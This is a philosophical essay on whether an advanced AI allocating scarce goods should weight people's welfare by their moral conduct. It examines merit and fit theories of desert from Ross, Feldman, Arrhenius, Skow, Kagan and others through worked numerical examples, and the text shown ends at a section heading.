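# Should an advanced AI give more weight to people who behave morally?

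## What it would mean for a machine to weight people by conduct

When an advanced AI shares out something scarce, such as medical care, aid money or protection from danger, it has to compare one person's gain or loss with another's. A person's weight is the number by which the AI multiplies that person's gain or loss before adding it to everyone else's. The weights are usually equal, but they could instead depend on moral conduct, meaning how well or badly a person has acted towards others, including the person's motives where they can be known.

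Suppose a machine has one dose of a painkiller, and two people need it equally. Ana has a long record of kindness, and Ben has one of cruelty. The dose would relieve either of them by the same amount, their pain has nothing to do with their past conduct, and the machine knows nothing else about them.

### The weighted sum

Write $u_A$ and $u_B$ for the welfare of Ana and Ben, and $w_A$ and $w_B$ for their weights. A machine that maximises weighted welfare looks for the option with the highest value of

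$$W = w_A u_A + w_B u_B.$$

Say the dose would raise either person's welfare by $g$. Giving it to Ana adds $w_A g$ to the total, and giving it to Ben adds $w_B g$. If the weights are equal the options tie, and the machine may as well toss a coin. If Ana's weight is 2 and Ben's is 1, Ana gets the dose. (Only the ratio matters. Weights of 200 and 100 would lead to the same choice.)

So far the weights have only broken a tie, but they have a larger effect when needs differ. At two to one, the machine gives Ana the dose even when it would spare her 6 units of pain and Ben 10, because her 6 units count as 12. Ben gets the dose only if he would gain more than twice as much as Ana. A rule that used conduct only to break ties would compare the unweighted gains and look at the records only if those gains were equal. Over a thousand exact ties between people like Ana and people like Ben, that rule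 would still give every dose to the kinder person.

The result also depends on what the machine is handing out. If the medicine were a liquid and each further drop did less good than the last, weights of two to one would no longer give Ana all of it. If welfare rose with the logarithm of the amount received, for instance, the best division would match the weights, and Ana would get two thirds. A weight of zero for Ben would mean ignoring his pain, and a negative weight would mean counting it as an improvement.

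The general version of this sum is standard in welfare economics, the branch of economics that ranks social outcomes. Rosenfeld and Xu (2025), in *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning*, recommend it for machine learning because learning systems increasingly decide who gets what. They multiply each person's utility by a weight $w(x)$, where $x$ is what the system has on record about the person, and average the results over the whole population. A "social planner" chooses the weights, and Rosenfeld and Xu point out that choosing $w(x) = 1$ for everybody is also a value judgement. A defender of equal weights therefore needs a better argument than that they are neutral.

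Economists have already proposed weights that depend on something like conduct. In 2016 Saez and Stantcheva proposed weights for tax policy that can distinguish deserved from undeserved income, and "deserving transfer beneficiaries" from "free loaders". They used an online survey to show how to turn public opinion into numbers. Their work is a precedent for the form of the idea but a weaker one for its content, since living off other people's taxes is very different from cruelty.

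A high weight does not guarantee help, either. *AllotNet* (2026) describes a model for allocating humanitarian aid, tested on an invented population, in which a moral score ranks households by need. Only 384 of the 1,000 households with the highest scores received anything, because the planner spent its budget wherever a dollar bought the most welfare. One household in the bottom half of the moral ranking yielded more welfare than the household ranked fourth (0.370 against 0.343), at a third of the cost. Likewise, if Ana's dose cost three times as much as Ben's, a dollar spent on Ben would do more weighted good even if Ana's relief counted twice as much as his. *AllotNet* also calls its top-ranked households "deserving", although the score measures how badly off they are, not how they behave.

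### What the weights could apply to

"Giving Ana more weight" could mean several things, and a person could accept some of them and refuse others.

The painkiller case concerns welfare, meaning how well someone's life or experience goes. A machine could also apply the weights to danger. Suppose it is driving a car, and whichever way it swerves, it risks injuring either Ana or Ben. If Ben's weight is half of Ana's, the machine would expose him to a 1.9 per cent chance of serious injury to spare her a 1 per cent chance of the same injury. The arithmetic is the same as in the painkiller case, because a risk of injury counts as an expected loss of welfare. But the two cases may differ morally, because withholding the painkiller leaves Ben as he was, while steering towards him puts him in danger for Ana's sake.

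Ben may want his neighbour humiliated. This is an antisocial preference, meaning a wish for another person to be harmed. A machine could give that wish no weight and still count Ben's headaches in full. It could treat a spiteful wish of Ana's the same way, since the rule depends on what the wish is for and requires no record of anyone's past conduct.

A machine could also give people who behave morally more say in its decisions. If it takes its goals partly from what people ask of it, Ana's requests could count for more than Ben's, as if she had extra votes. The obvious reason to do this is that a cruel person with influence may use it to hurt others. That is a reason to limit Ben's influence over the machine, but not to leave him in pain.

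### Desert and entitlement

Most people who would give Ana the dose would probably say she deserves it. Moral desert is what a person ought to receive, good or bad, because of moral conduct or character. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Desert* breaks such claims into parts. Somebody (the deserver) deserves something (the desert) because of some feature (the desert base), and often from someone in particular (the distributor). A student deserves a high grade from her teacher for excellent work. In Ana's case, the claim would be that she deserves the painkiller from the machine because of her kindness.

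The claim has several weaknesses, including the link between kindness and painkillers. The philosopher Joel Feinberg held that, at the most basic level, people deserve only attitudes, such as approval or disapproval, and that they deserve prizes or penalties only as fitting expressions of those attitudes. If Feinberg is right, Ana deserves approval, but someone still has to show that relieving her pain is a fitting way to express it.

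The desert base, meaning whatever makes a person deserving, can also be challenged, because conduct is not the only candidate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a child who falls ill through no fault of his own and deserves his parents' care. By the same reasoning, Ben may deserve relief simply because he is in pain. In that case both of them deserve the dose, and the dispute is over whether kindness strengthens a claim based on need.

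It is also unclear why the machine should be the one to give people what they deserve. The people Ana has helped may owe her gratitude, and a court may have a duty to sentence Ben, but the machine has never met either of them. Some claims about desert don't specify who should give people what they deserve. Believers who think that the virtuous deserve happiness in heaven, for example, presumably leave that to God. A machine that adjusted every dose and every risk to people's moral records would be taking on the role that these believers leave to God.

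Desert also differs from entitlement, which depends on the rules actually in force. In the encyclopedia's example, a wealthy grandfather leaves everything to a vicious, rich grandchild who never treated him with respect, and nothing to a virtuous, poor one who was always caring. The vicious grandchild is legally entitled to the fortune but does not deserve it. The virtuous grandchild may deserve at least some of it but has no legal claim. A machine acting as executor would have to give the fortune to the vicious grandchild, and would be putting desert above the law if it gave the money to the other.

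The grandchildren differ in wealth as well as virtue, so a reader who sides with the poor one may be responding to need. Ana and Ben need the dose equally, so need can't explain a preference for one of them. Deserving something is also different from being legally entitled to it. If a parliament gave kind people priority for painkillers, Ana would be entitled to the dose, but people could still argue about whether she deserved it.

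Ben may deserve a fine or contempt, but his pain may still count for as much as anyone's. A prison doctor can consistently believe both. To conclude that Ben's pain counts for less because he deserves less, we also need a theory of value or an argument about consequences.

### A proposal for machines

David Cooper's *Computational Morality (Part 1)*, posted on the forum LessWrong on 17 April 2018, sets out a moral system for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine with the full range of human intellectual abilities. Cooper describes himself as an independent builder of such systems. He conceded in the comments that he had not studied moral philosophy in much depth, and readers voted the post down. It still deserves close attention because it states the idea of weighting people by conduct outright and the commenters made him defend it.

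Cooper asks the machine to reason as if it had to live every life in turn. By this reasoning, a dictator who murders millions for the sake of one luxurious life loses far more than he gains, because he will have to live his victims' lives too. The rule covers animals and any visiting aliens, but a million worms on one trolley track do not outweigh a human on the other. Someone who had to live all those lives would lose little by dying early as a worm and a great deal by dying early as the human. The machine would keep a database of how good or bad experiences feel, add up the harms and gains of each option, and choose the best one.

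Cooper argues that all future people may be our descendants, so it makes no sense to favour some over others. Almost in passing, he makes an exception for favouring people because of "their own individual morality". He applies this exception to a car when a child steps into the road. The car can hit him, swerve into an oncoming lorry, or swerve into a group of children at the roadside. Without further information, Cooper thinks it should hit the child in the road. But in his example a network of devices tracks everyone, and its data show that this child is kind and sensible, and that the others are vicious bullies who regularly pick on him and probably pushed him. Cooper concludes that the car should drive into the bullies.

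Cooper keeps adding facts. If everyone in the car is a would-be terrorist planning a massive attack, except for one terminally ill child, perhaps the car should hit the lorry after all. If the lorry carries explosives, the car should again hit the bullies.

Suppose there are five bullies, each would lose as much by dying as the kind child would, and nothing else is at stake. Swerving into them then does less weighted harm than hitting him only if each bully counts for less than a fifth as much as he does. Cooper gives no figure. His story also combines two different reasons to favour the child, since the bullies have a bad record and probably caused the danger. When challenged in the comments, he relied on the second reason, saying that if bullies push a child into the road and a car can hit them instead of the child, it should. That defence would not apply if the child had tripped. It does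 not apply to Ana and Ben either, because Ben did nothing to put Ana in pain.

The terrorists add a third reason, the harm they would do if they lived. Desert is an awkward explanation for this reason, since many philosophers hold that people cannot deserve something because of a feature they don't yet have. That is one explanation of why it is wrong to punish people for crimes they have yet to commit. Prevention is a simpler explanation and doesn't require unequal weights. Elsewhere in the post, Cooper imagines five people on trolley tracks, four aged 90 and one aged 20, all so stupid that each is likely to kill a random stranger every decade. He would have the trolley hit the 20-year-old, who has the most decades left. His choice counts the strangers' likely deaths, so it doesn't require giving the 20-year-old's own life less weight.

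### Where the proposal comes under strain

Living every life in turn leads to weighting everyone equally. Someone who had to live both Ana's life and Ben's would feel Ben's pain as sharply as Ana's, and would have no reason to take double the pain as Ben for a milder relief as Ana. In *Computational Morality (Part 3)*, posted a week later, Cooper writes that imagining oneself as all the people involved "forces us to be unbiased", and he likens the method to John Rawls's idea that moral acts are those we would all agree to if we had no bias. The exception for conduct does not follow from this exercise, so it needs a separate argument.

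One commenter, who would give Hitler a thousandth of Gandhi's moral worth, asked for a machine that weights people by conduct and saw no reason to begin from equality. Cooper answered that a correctly programmed machine has no bias to begin with, but will start to favour some people once it takes their actions into account. He said this is justified because more moral people "do less harm" and because favouring them "teaches people to behave better", which reduces suffering.

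Both grounds concern effects on other people, which are already in the sum at full and equal weight. On this reading, Cooper's machine treats Ben worse because doing so is useful, not because it thinks his pain matters less. That fits Cooper's remark that someone who had to live the lives of both an exploiter and the exploited would have a better time overall if the exploiter received just the right amount of punishment. But then this argument gives the machine no reason to prefer Ana when favouring her has no use, for example if nobody will ever learn who got the painkiller and neither she nor Ben will affect anyone again.

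Other comments don't fit that reading. Cooper describes a donor who can relieve only one of several people suffering from painful conditions, which is nearly the case of Ana and Ben. He says that knowing how good or bad these people are might change the answer, and that one could calculate how much suffering their past actions caused "to undeserving others". This calculation measures past harm, which no painkiller can now prevent. It also seems circular, because to know how much Ben's cruelty should count against him, the machine must know whether his victims deserved it, which depends on how they treated others, and so on.

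Punishment raises the same problem. The post states that equality requires a torturer of animals to suffer as much as the animals did. A commenter objected that this was retributive justice, the view that wrongdoers should suffer because they have earned it, and that it did not follow from the method. The objection is a good one, because someone who had to live every life would already have experienced the animals' suffering, and would gain nothing from suffering again as the torturer unless it prevented further torture. Cooper then withdrew the word "requires" and said instead that the torturer *deserves* to suffer that much, and that inflicting the suffering may be desirable as a deterrent.

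In another reply in the thread, however, Cooper called retributive justice "inherently a bad idea", because there is no free will and bad people are not to blame for being the way they are. If the torturer is not to blame, the usual ground for saying that he deserves to suffer no longer applies, and deterrence is the only reason left for making him suffer. Cooper's position becomes consistent if he gives up the claim about desert and keeps the appeal to consequences. But kind people would then no longer count for more in their own right, which is what many readers would take "favouring the more moral" to mean.

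### Four answers

Cooper's appeal to consequences is one of four main answers to the case of Ana and Ben.

- The machine should help Ana because of what she deserves, either because each unit of a deserving person's welfare is worth more (the merit view) or because an outcome is better the closer each person's welfare is to the level that person deserves (the fit view).
- The machine should favour Ana because favouring the well-behaved leads people to behave better, and so reduces suffering.
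- The machine should ignore both records unless one of the two is responsible for the harm it is now sharing out, in which case that person is liable, having lost the full claim to be spared it.
- The machine should give the same weight to the same gain, whoever has it and whatever that person has done, and so it should toss a coin.

These answers diverge when the case changes slightly. If the choice stays secret forever, favouring Ana can't encourage anyone to behave better, but she still deserves the same as before. If Ben injured Ana and was hurt while attacking her, someone who believes in liability would now give her the dose instead of tossing a coin, while someone who believes in equal weights would still toss one.

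The views disagree about whether past conduct matters when it will have no further consequences, and whether it must be connected to the harm at hand. They also disagree about whether a machine that favours Ana can be impartial. One formal test of impartiality, anonymity, requires an outcome to remain equally good if people swap welfare levels. The argument from desert requires Ben to be responsible for his cruelty in some sense that doubts about free will do not undermine, whereas the argument from incentives does not require blame. Every view except the last requires a machine that can find out what Ben did and someone with the authority to decide how much it should count against him.

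## The view that deserved welfare is worth more in itself

In *The Right and the Good* (1930), W. D. Ross asked readers to compare two imaginary universes with the same amounts of virtue, vice, pleasure and pain. In the first, the virtuous are happy and the vicious are miserable. In the second, the reverse is true. Ross thought very few people would hesitate to call the first universe much better. Someone who cares only about total happiness has to call them equally good.

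This is probably the best argument for giving Ana the painkiller because she deserves it. Both universes contain equal virtue, so the effect of rewards on people's behaviour can't be a reason to prefer the first. Ross concluded that happiness in proportion to virtue is a fourth good, distinct from virtue, knowledge and pleasure. But he didn't say how the vicious in the second universe came to be happy. A reader who pictures them living off the virtuous may be objecting to exploitation, which would be a reason to stop the exploitation but not to withhold a painkiller from Ben.

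Immanuel Kant had defended a similar ideal in the 1780s. His highest good is virtue together with happiness in exact proportion to it, and he described virtue as worthiness to be happy. But he thought we could hope for that proportion only if God exists to bring it about. Ross reports Kant's simpler advice to individuals as "seek to make yourself good and other people happy".

Ross applied the idea to individual choices. If he could produce 1,000 units of good for a very good man or 1,001 for a very bad one, he would not think it self-evidently right to choose the larger amount. This example supports only a tiny difference in weight, since any ratio above 1.001 to 1 favours the good man. Ross also treated justice as a *prima facie* duty, which holds unless a more pressing duty overrides it. Others include keeping promises, showing gratitude and not injuring people, and he offered hardly any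 general rules for comparing these duties. A machine that maximises a weighted sum needs far more exact instructions than Ross was willing to give.

Thomas Hurka explains in *Value Theory* that some philosophers test whether something is intrinsically good by imagining a universe that contains nothing else. If we imagine an hour of pain relief this way, the universe contains no person with a history of kindness. Someone who thinks deserved welfare is worth more in itself must therefore either use a looser definition of "in itself" or say that the valuable thing is Ana's relief together with what she deserves, rather than the relief alone.

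### Feldman's desert-adjusted utilitarianism

The American philosopher Fred Feldman (1997) wanted to answer the complaint that utilitarianism ignores justice. In *Adjusting utility for justice*, he describes two groups of people. The Haves have always enjoyed themselves, using goods they stole from the Have Nots, and they are cruel to their victims. The Have Nots have suffered all their lives, and they treat everybody with respect, including the Haves. You can give some extra goods to either group, and the resulting pleasure will be the same. A utilitarian who looks only at that pleasure has no reason to prefer either group.

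Most readers will side with the Have Nots, but the case gives them at least three reasons to do so. The Have Nots are kinder and worse off, and they are the rightful owners of what the Haves enjoy. Ana and Ben differ only in kindness, so the preference is likely to be weaker. This mixture of reasons doesn't trouble Feldman, because his broad notion of desert includes moral worthiness, past effort, rights, and whether someone has already had too much or too little pleasure. A machine that followed his theory would weight people by more than their conduct.

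Feldman still adds up pleasures and pains, but he adjusts the value of each one according to what the person deserves. He states the adjustment in six principles.

| What the person deserves | Goodness of that person's pleasure | Badness of that person's pain |
|---|---|---|
| Some pleasure | Greater | Greater |
| Neither pleasure nor pain | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Some pain | Smaller | Smaller |

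The Swedish philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, in *Desert as Fit*, puts the first of these principles into symbols. Let $p$ be the pleasure in a life, counting pain as negative, let $d$ be the pleasure the person deserves, and let $V(p,d)$ be the value of the life. Then

$$V(p,d_1) > V(p,d_2) \quad \text{whenever } p>0 \text{ and } d_1>d_2\geq 0.$$

By Feldman's first principle, the same pleasure is worth more when a more deserving person has it. But the values he gave to particular lives conflict with this. He held that a person who deserves one unit of pleasure and gets it has a life worth 2, while a person who deserves 100 units and gets one has a life worth −49. The second person has as much pleasure as the first and is far more deserving, so by the first principle her life should be worth more than 2.

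Persson (1997), in *Ambiguities in Feldman's Desert-adjusted Values*, attributed the problem to Feldman's confusing two ideas: the merit view, that a deserving person's welfare is worth more, and the fit view, that welfare should match desert. The six principles express the merit view, but the figure of −49 makes sense only on the fit view, because getting 1 when you deserve 100 is a very bad fit. Persson also considered a combination of the two views and rejected all three readings, partly because they leave out comparisons between people.

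### Pleasure plus fit

Arrhenius kept the fit view and separated the two things that Feldman had mixed. On his version, the value of a life is the pleasure in it plus the value of the fit between pleasure and desert:

$$V(p,d) = p + F(p,d).$$

The troublesome life then makes sense. Its one unit of pleasure is worth 1, so if the whole life is worth −49, the mismatch must be worth −50. We can be glad of the pleasure and still regret that there was so little of it.

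To see how this differs from giving Ana a larger weight, suppose $F$ is minus the gap between what a person has and what they deserve, so that $V = p - |p-d|$. Ana deserves 10 and Ben deserves 2.

If Ana and Ben each have 4 units of pleasure, Ana's life is worth 4 − 6 = −2. One more unit would bring it to 5 − 5 = 0, a gain of 2. Ben's life is worth 4 − 2 = 2, and one more unit would still leave it at 5 − 3 = 2, because the extra pleasure takes him further above what he deserves.

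Now suppose Ana has 12 and Ben has 0. Another unit for Ana is worth 0, since she already has more than she deserves, and a unit for Ben is worth 2. The order has reversed, although neither has become kinder or crueller. Merit weights that count Ana's welfare twice as much as Ben's would favour Ana in both cases.

On the fit view, the machine has to consider how well Ana's and Ben's lives have gone, as well as how they have behaved. Hurka notes in *Desert: Individualistic and Holistic* that claims about moral desert usually concern whole lives. The machine would therefore need to estimate each person's happiness from childhood onwards. If Ana has had a charmed life and Ben a wretched one, it may well be Ben who should get the dose.

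The philosopher Erik Carlson proposed two tests that a theory of this kind should pass, and Arrhenius uses both. The first is that if there is exactly enough welfare to give everyone what they deserve, no other division should be as good as that one. The second is that people who deserve the same should get the same. Carlson showed that Feldman's theory fails both tests and sometimes requires unequal shares for equally deserving people.

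Fixed merit weights are little better. Suppose there are 12 units to divide between Ana and Ben, who deserve 10 and 2. With weights of two to one in Ana's favour, giving them what they deserve scores 22, but giving all 12 to Ana scores 24. A machine that maximised this score would give Ana more than she deserves and leave Ben with nothing. With the fit formula, the deserved division scores 12 and giving everything to Ana scores 8.

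The simple gap formula fails the test of equal shares, however. If two people each deserve 10 and there are 10 units to go round, a split of five each leaves gaps of 5 and 5, and a split of eight and two leaves gaps of 2 and 8. Both pairs of gaps add up to 10, so the formula ranks the two splits equally. Arrhenius therefore adds the principle that a given improvement in fit matters more the further a person is from what they deserve. One way to apply this is to square the gaps, which gives the equal split a penalty of 25 + 25 = 50 and the unequal split a penalty of 4 + 64 = 68. Arrhenius proves that his principles make equal shares best for any number of equally deserving people.

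Squaring the gap between what people have and what they deserve doesn't account for how large the gap is relative to what they deserve. Arrhenius asks whether one unit of pleasure should go to a person who has 1 and deserves 2, or to a person who has 99 and deserves 100. Both are one unit short, but the first has only half of what she deserves, while the second has 99%, and Arrhenius thinks the first should get the unit. Any formula that depends only on the size of the gap treats them alike. Measuring the gap as a share of what each person deserves would distinguish the two cases.

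Carlson's own formula has the same problem. For someone who has less than they deserve, it gives the life a value of $d-(d-p)^m$, with $m$ greater than 1. Persson raised the further problem of how large $m$ should be. If $m$ is 2, the life of a person who deserves 10 and has 6 gets a value of 10 − 16 = −6, so a fairly pleasant life counts as worse than nothing. If $m$ is close to 1, the value is close to $p$, so it hardly matters who gets the welfare.

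### Skow's formula and the choice of numbers

Skow (2011), in *How to adjust utility for desert*, calls the situation an "embarrassment of riches". It is easy to come up with rough ideas about desert, but too many mathematical functions fit them, so he selects one and defends it. The philosopher Knut Olav Skarsaune, in *Deservingness Transfers*, calculates some values with Skow's function, and the following formula reproduces them:

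$$V = d\,\ln\left[\frac{e}{2}\left(1+\frac{p}{d}\right)\right].$$

Here $\ln$ is the natural logarithm, $e$ is about 2.718, and $p$ now stands for welfare of any kind. When people have exactly what they deserve, the logarithm equals 1 and $V$ equals $d$. A small addition to a person's welfare is worth $d/(d+p)$ per unit, and this is the person's weight. Ana's weight rises with what she deserves and falls with what she already has. Two people who have the same fraction of what they deserve get the same weight, so the best way to divide a fixed total is in proportion to desert. If there were only 6 units for Ana and Ben, the best division would give Ana 5 and Ben 1.

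The table below gives the value of one more unit of welfare under several rules. The shortfall rule penalises having less than one deserves but not having more. Arrhenius (2007) describes such a rule in *Meritarian Axiologies and Distributive Justice* as an option for anyone who thinks justice requires only that people have at least what they merit.

| Rule | Both have 4: to Ana | Both have 4: to Ben | Ana has 12, Ben 0: to Ana | Ana has 12, Ben 0: to Ben |
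|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merit weights of 2 and 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Pleasure minus gap | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Pleasure minus shortfall | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Skow's function | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.81 |

Skow's function is practical for designing an AI because the weight $d/(d+p)$ is always above zero, so the AI would never have a reason to make anyone worse off as an end in itself. The function also gives the answer Arrhenius wanted about the person who has half of what she deserves. But Skow meant it only for cases where welfare and desert are both positive, so it leaves out anyone whose life contains more misery than happiness.

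All the fit rules need numbers for what people deserve, and nobody knows how to get them. Arrhenius admits that, to his knowledge, no defender of a merit-based theory has shown how to turn a ranking of people by merit into amounts of welfare. If everyone agreed that Ana was kinder than Ben, they still wouldn't know whether she deserved five times as much happiness as he does or 5 per cent more. This problem would remain even if the AI could measure conduct perfectly. Philosophers are still proposing equations. Kershnar and Tooley (2022), in *The Mathematics of Desert*, set out principles that a correct equation must satisfy and argue that theirs does.

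### Putting the guilty at the back of the queue

The American philosopher Shelly Kagan (2005), in *The Geometry of Desert*, starts with a case much like that of Ana and Ben. A factory explosion has injured two workers, Amos and Boris, and there is only one dose of painkiller. If they are otherwise alike, we should flip a coin. But if Boris caused the explosion by negligence and Amos is blameless, most people would rather give the dose to Amos. Kagan calls this principle "fault forfeits first", a phrase he takes from Feinberg. Amos has priority, but if there were two doses, Boris should get the second.

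The judgement about Boris is plausible, but it may not apply to Ben. Boris caused the explosion that injured both men, whereas Ben's cruelty had nothing to do with anyone's present pain. Kagan moves from fault for the explosion to vice in general without a separate argument. Someone who thinks that only responsibility for the present harm matters could put Boris last and still toss a coin to choose between Ana and Ben.

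Kagan considers applying the principle by discounting each person's welfare. A slightly culpable person's gains might lose 20 per cent of their weight, and a highly vicious person's gains 70 per cent. The size of the benefit still matters. If Larry's discount is 20 per cent and Tom's is 40 per cent, then 10 units for Larry count as 8 and 15 units for Tom count as 9, so we should help Tom.

These discounts are merit weights, and Kagan eventually finds them inadequate. A single weight per person can't represent the idea that the person deserves a particular level of welfare. He replaces the weight with a graph shaped like a mountain. The value of the outcome, as far as desert goes, rises with the person's welfare up to the deserved level, then falls if the person gets more.

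Kagan also thinks that getting less than one deserves is worse when it happens to a saint than to a sinner, and that getting more is worse when it happens to a sinner. Suppose both could have exactly what they deserve, except that one of them must have 10 units of welfare too few. Kagan thinks it should be the sinner. If one of them must instead have 10 units too many, he thinks it should be the saint.

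This conflicts with Arrhenius's judgement about the person who has 1 unit of welfare and deserves 2. Suppose she deserves less because she is less virtuous than the person who has 99 and deserves 100. Each is one unit short, so by Kagan's reasoning the spare unit should go to the more virtuous person, who already has 99 per cent of what she deserves. Arrhenius would give it to the person who has half. Both views start from the idea that welfare should match desert, but an AI's designer would have to choose between them.

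Kagan leaves open whether it is equally important for everyone to get what they deserve, or more important for people who deserve a great deal. If it is equally important, Ben's getting his 2 units does as much good as Ana's getting her 10. Hurka thinks it is more important for people who deserve more, and holds that giving the ideal reward to a person who is twice as virtuous does twice as much good.

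### Comparing people with one another

So far, what Ben ought to have has depended only on Ben. Persson thought that justice also involves comparing people, and Ross came to a similar view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he described justice in a later book as a matter of relations between individuals. Kagan and Hurka accept both desert that depends on the person alone and desert that depends on how people compare. In one of Kagan's cases, Bertha is far more virtuous than Alfred and has exactly what she deserves, but Alfred has more than either of them deserves. Bertha should keep exactly what she has if we judge her alone, but she should have more if we compare her with Alfred.

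The obvious rule for such comparisons is proportion, so that a person who is twice as virtuous should be twice as well off. Hurka scores distributions by how closely they follow this rule, from 5 for perfect proportion to −10 for its exact opposite. He recognizes that proportion can't be all there is to desert, because two equally virtuous people are in perfect proportion whether each has one unit of pleasure or a thousand.

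Kagan rejects the rule of proportion because it breaks down when someone deserves to suffer. Suppose a man deserves −10 and a more virtuous woman deserves 20, but the man is at −5, which is better than he deserves. To keep the ratio, she should have only 10. It is absurd for her to lose half of what she deserves because he suffered less than he deserved. Kagan proposes instead that comparative desert is satisfied when everyone's situation departs from what they deserve in the same direction and each departure is equally bad.

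Kagan's proposal also has an ugly consequence. Suppose Ana deserves 10 but has 6, and nobody can help her. If a missing unit mattered equally for both of them, Ben would also have to be 4 units short to satisfy comparative desert. He deserves 2, so he would be at −2. Kagan thinks missing units matter less for the less virtuous, so Ben would have to be lower still. As Kagan says, other values may outweigh comparative desert, but it would still give the machine some reason to make Ben miserable merely because Ana is less happy than she deserves to be.

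Hurka accepts a milder version of this result. He thinks that if two equally virtuous people both have less than they deserve, and one is better off than the other, bringing the better-off one down would be an improvement in one respect. Neil Feit and Stephen Kershnar disagree. In *Explaining the Geometry of Desert*, they imagine two saints, Sebastian and Thomas, who both deserve 20 units and are stranded on separate islands. Sebastian has 8 units and Thomas has 4. Sebastian then loses part of his hand to an infection, which brings him down to 4. If comparison mattered, this would be a little less bad than the same infection would be if Thomas had never existed, but they think it would be just as bad.

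Hurka's best evidence comes from the death penalty. Many people object when courts execute black murderers more often than white ones, even if every murderer deserves to die, and they seem to be objecting to the uneven pattern. Feit and Kershnar reply with a case in which juries unknowingly condemn good-looking murderers more often than ugly ones. That pattern is equally uneven but seems a much weaker reason to abolish the penalty, so they conclude that racism and the harm it does are what trouble us in the real case.

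Their reply is persuasive, and comparative desert is less necessary anyway given Arrhenius's principles, which already favour equal shares for equally deserving people without giving anyone a reason to make the luckier person worse off. Rendall, by contrast, argues that all desert claims in distributive justice are comparative. But he also holds that the worse-off have stronger claims, other things being equal, so his version would often direct help to people in need rather than to kinder people.

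### Whether the wicked deserve to suffer

In the universe Ross considers better, the vicious are miserable. Someone who prefers that universe may seem committed to saying that their misery is good. If so, an AI that promotes the good has a reason to cause it.

Negative weights would have this result. Kagan imagines a vicious man called Dorian whose weight is −0.3. Ten units of pain for Dorian would count as an improvement of 3, a hundred units as an improvement of 30, and so on without limit. A maximising machine would therefore hurt him as much as it could. Kagan points out that even retributivists should reject this, because someone can deserve to suffer without deserving unlimited suffering. They can hold that Dorian deserves a specific level of misery and no more, but the machine would still have a reason to hurt him until he reached it.

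Hurka tries to give a less sinister account of deserved suffering. He objects that Feldman's theory makes deserved pain purely good, so that we ought to watch a punishment with simple pleasure. On Hurka's account, the pain and the vice are both still evils, but it is a separate good that they occur in the same life. He thinks we should feel some satisfaction that justice is being done, and also pain at the suffering.

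Hurka's reply is a better account of how a decent person would feel, but a maximising machine acts on the total value. Suppose Ben deserves 5 units of pain and has had none. Let $V = p - k|p-d|$, where $p$ is the pleasure he has had, $d$ is the pleasure he deserves (pain counts as negative), and $k$ is the importance of fit compared with pleasure. Leaving him alone gives $-5k$, and inflicting the 5 units gives −5. If $k$ is 2, hurting him is better, because −5 is higher than −10. If $k$ is below 1, hurting him is always worse. Hurka's reply therefore restrains the machine only if the pain is a greater evil than the fit is a good.

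Hurka argues that in criminal justice, punishing an innocent person is worse than punishing a guilty one is good, which is a reason for caution about mistakes. A machine that accepted this would need to be more than 50 per cent sure of someone's guilt before desert could make punishment worthwhile, but that is a low bar for deliberately causing pain.

Kagan describes a more humane view, held by people he calls moderates, that nobody deserves to suffer, however vicious they are. Moderates can still put Ben behind Ana when there is only one dose, so they can keep most of the appeal of the argument from desert. But moderation on its own only rules out deserved misery. If Ben has 4 units of happiness, deserves 2, and $k$ is again 2, his life is worth 0. Destroying half of his happiness would raise that to 2, although nobody would benefit.

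The philosopher Peter Vallentyne called his 1995 reply to Feldman *Taking Justice Too Seriously*, and the phrase suits any theory with this result. (Vallentyne was not hostile to the whole project. According to Skarsaune, he developed a desert-adjusted theory himself without officially endorsing it.)

The shortfall rule avoids the problem, because it does not penalise Ben for having too much. Combined with the moderate view, it also ranks the two universes as Ross does. Suppose the virtuous person deserves 10 and the vicious person deserves 0, and in each universe one of them has 10 and the other has −10. The total value is −10 if the virtuous person has the 10, and −20 if the vicious person does. The first universe is better, even though misery counts as bad in both, whoever suffers it. Ross's comparison therefore doesn't show that anyone deserves to suffer, and a machine could act on it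 without ever having desert as a reason to hurt people.

### Changing what people deserve

Skarsaune's objection applies even to this mild version. If outcomes are better when welfare matches desert, we can improve the match either by moving welfare towards the deserving or by leaving welfare as it is and changing how deserving people are.

He imagines two people on a desert island, Happy Nasty and Unhappy Nice. We can't affect their welfare. We can arrange for Nasty to find Derek Parfit's work of moral philosophy, *Reasons and Persons*, but Nice will then unavoidably find Donald Trump's *The Art of the Deal*. As a result, Nasty will become a little more virtuous and Nice a little less.

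On Skow's function, this raises the total value from 6.7 to 7.9, because the value of Nasty's 10 units of welfare rises from 2.7 to 4.2 while the value of Nice's single unit falls only from 4.0 to 3.7. Giving Nice one more unit of welfare instead would raise the total only to about 7.6. So on this function it is better to corrupt a good, unhappy person in order to morally improve a bad, happy one than to make the good person a little happier.

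Merit weights have the same fault. If Nasty has 10 units at a weight of 1 and Nice has 1 unit at a weight of 2, the total is 12. Shifting 0.1 of weight from Nice to Nasty raises the total to 12.9. Under the shortfall rule, making Nice less virtuous counts as an improvement even if Nasty stays the same, because Nice's welfare is then closer to what she deserves.

Skarsaune also describes a divided society in which changes to state television could make the rich slightly more virtuous and the poor slightly less so. A machine that talked to millions of people every day would have at least as much influence over their characters.

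Skarsaune argues against combining a desert-based ranking of outcomes with the rule that we should always produce the best outcome. A defender can keep the ranking and add a rule against making people less deserving. Skarsaune answers that it would be odd to have only that rule and none against theft or murder, and that adding those rules too would give up the simplicity that made the theory attractive. Someone designing an AI might not mind losing that simplicity, and would probably want a rule against corrupting people anyway.

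But a rule against corruption doesn't cover every case. Some people are cheerful by temperament, and others are gloomy whatever happens to them. On the desert-based ranking, parents and teachers should put more effort into the moral education of cheerful children, because those children will be happy anyway and their happiness is worth more if they deserve it. This policy is hard to defend, even though it makes nobody less virtuous.

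The philosopher Richard Arneson anticipated a weaker form of the objection, in which someone becomes less deserving and nobody becomes more so. He replied that it is good in itself for people to be deserving, but this doesn't help when one person's loss of desert is matched by another's gain. He also suggested that we may be unable to affect how deserving other people are. Skarsaune points out that parents affect their children's virtue, their deeds and even how hard they try, which also raises doubts about whether anyone is responsible enough to deserve anything. To keep Arneson's suggestion, we would have to say that nothing other people can influence counts towards desert. Then neither Ana's kindness nor Ben's cruelty would count, and the machine would have no desert-based reason to choose between them.

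## The view that favouring the well-behaved reduces suffering

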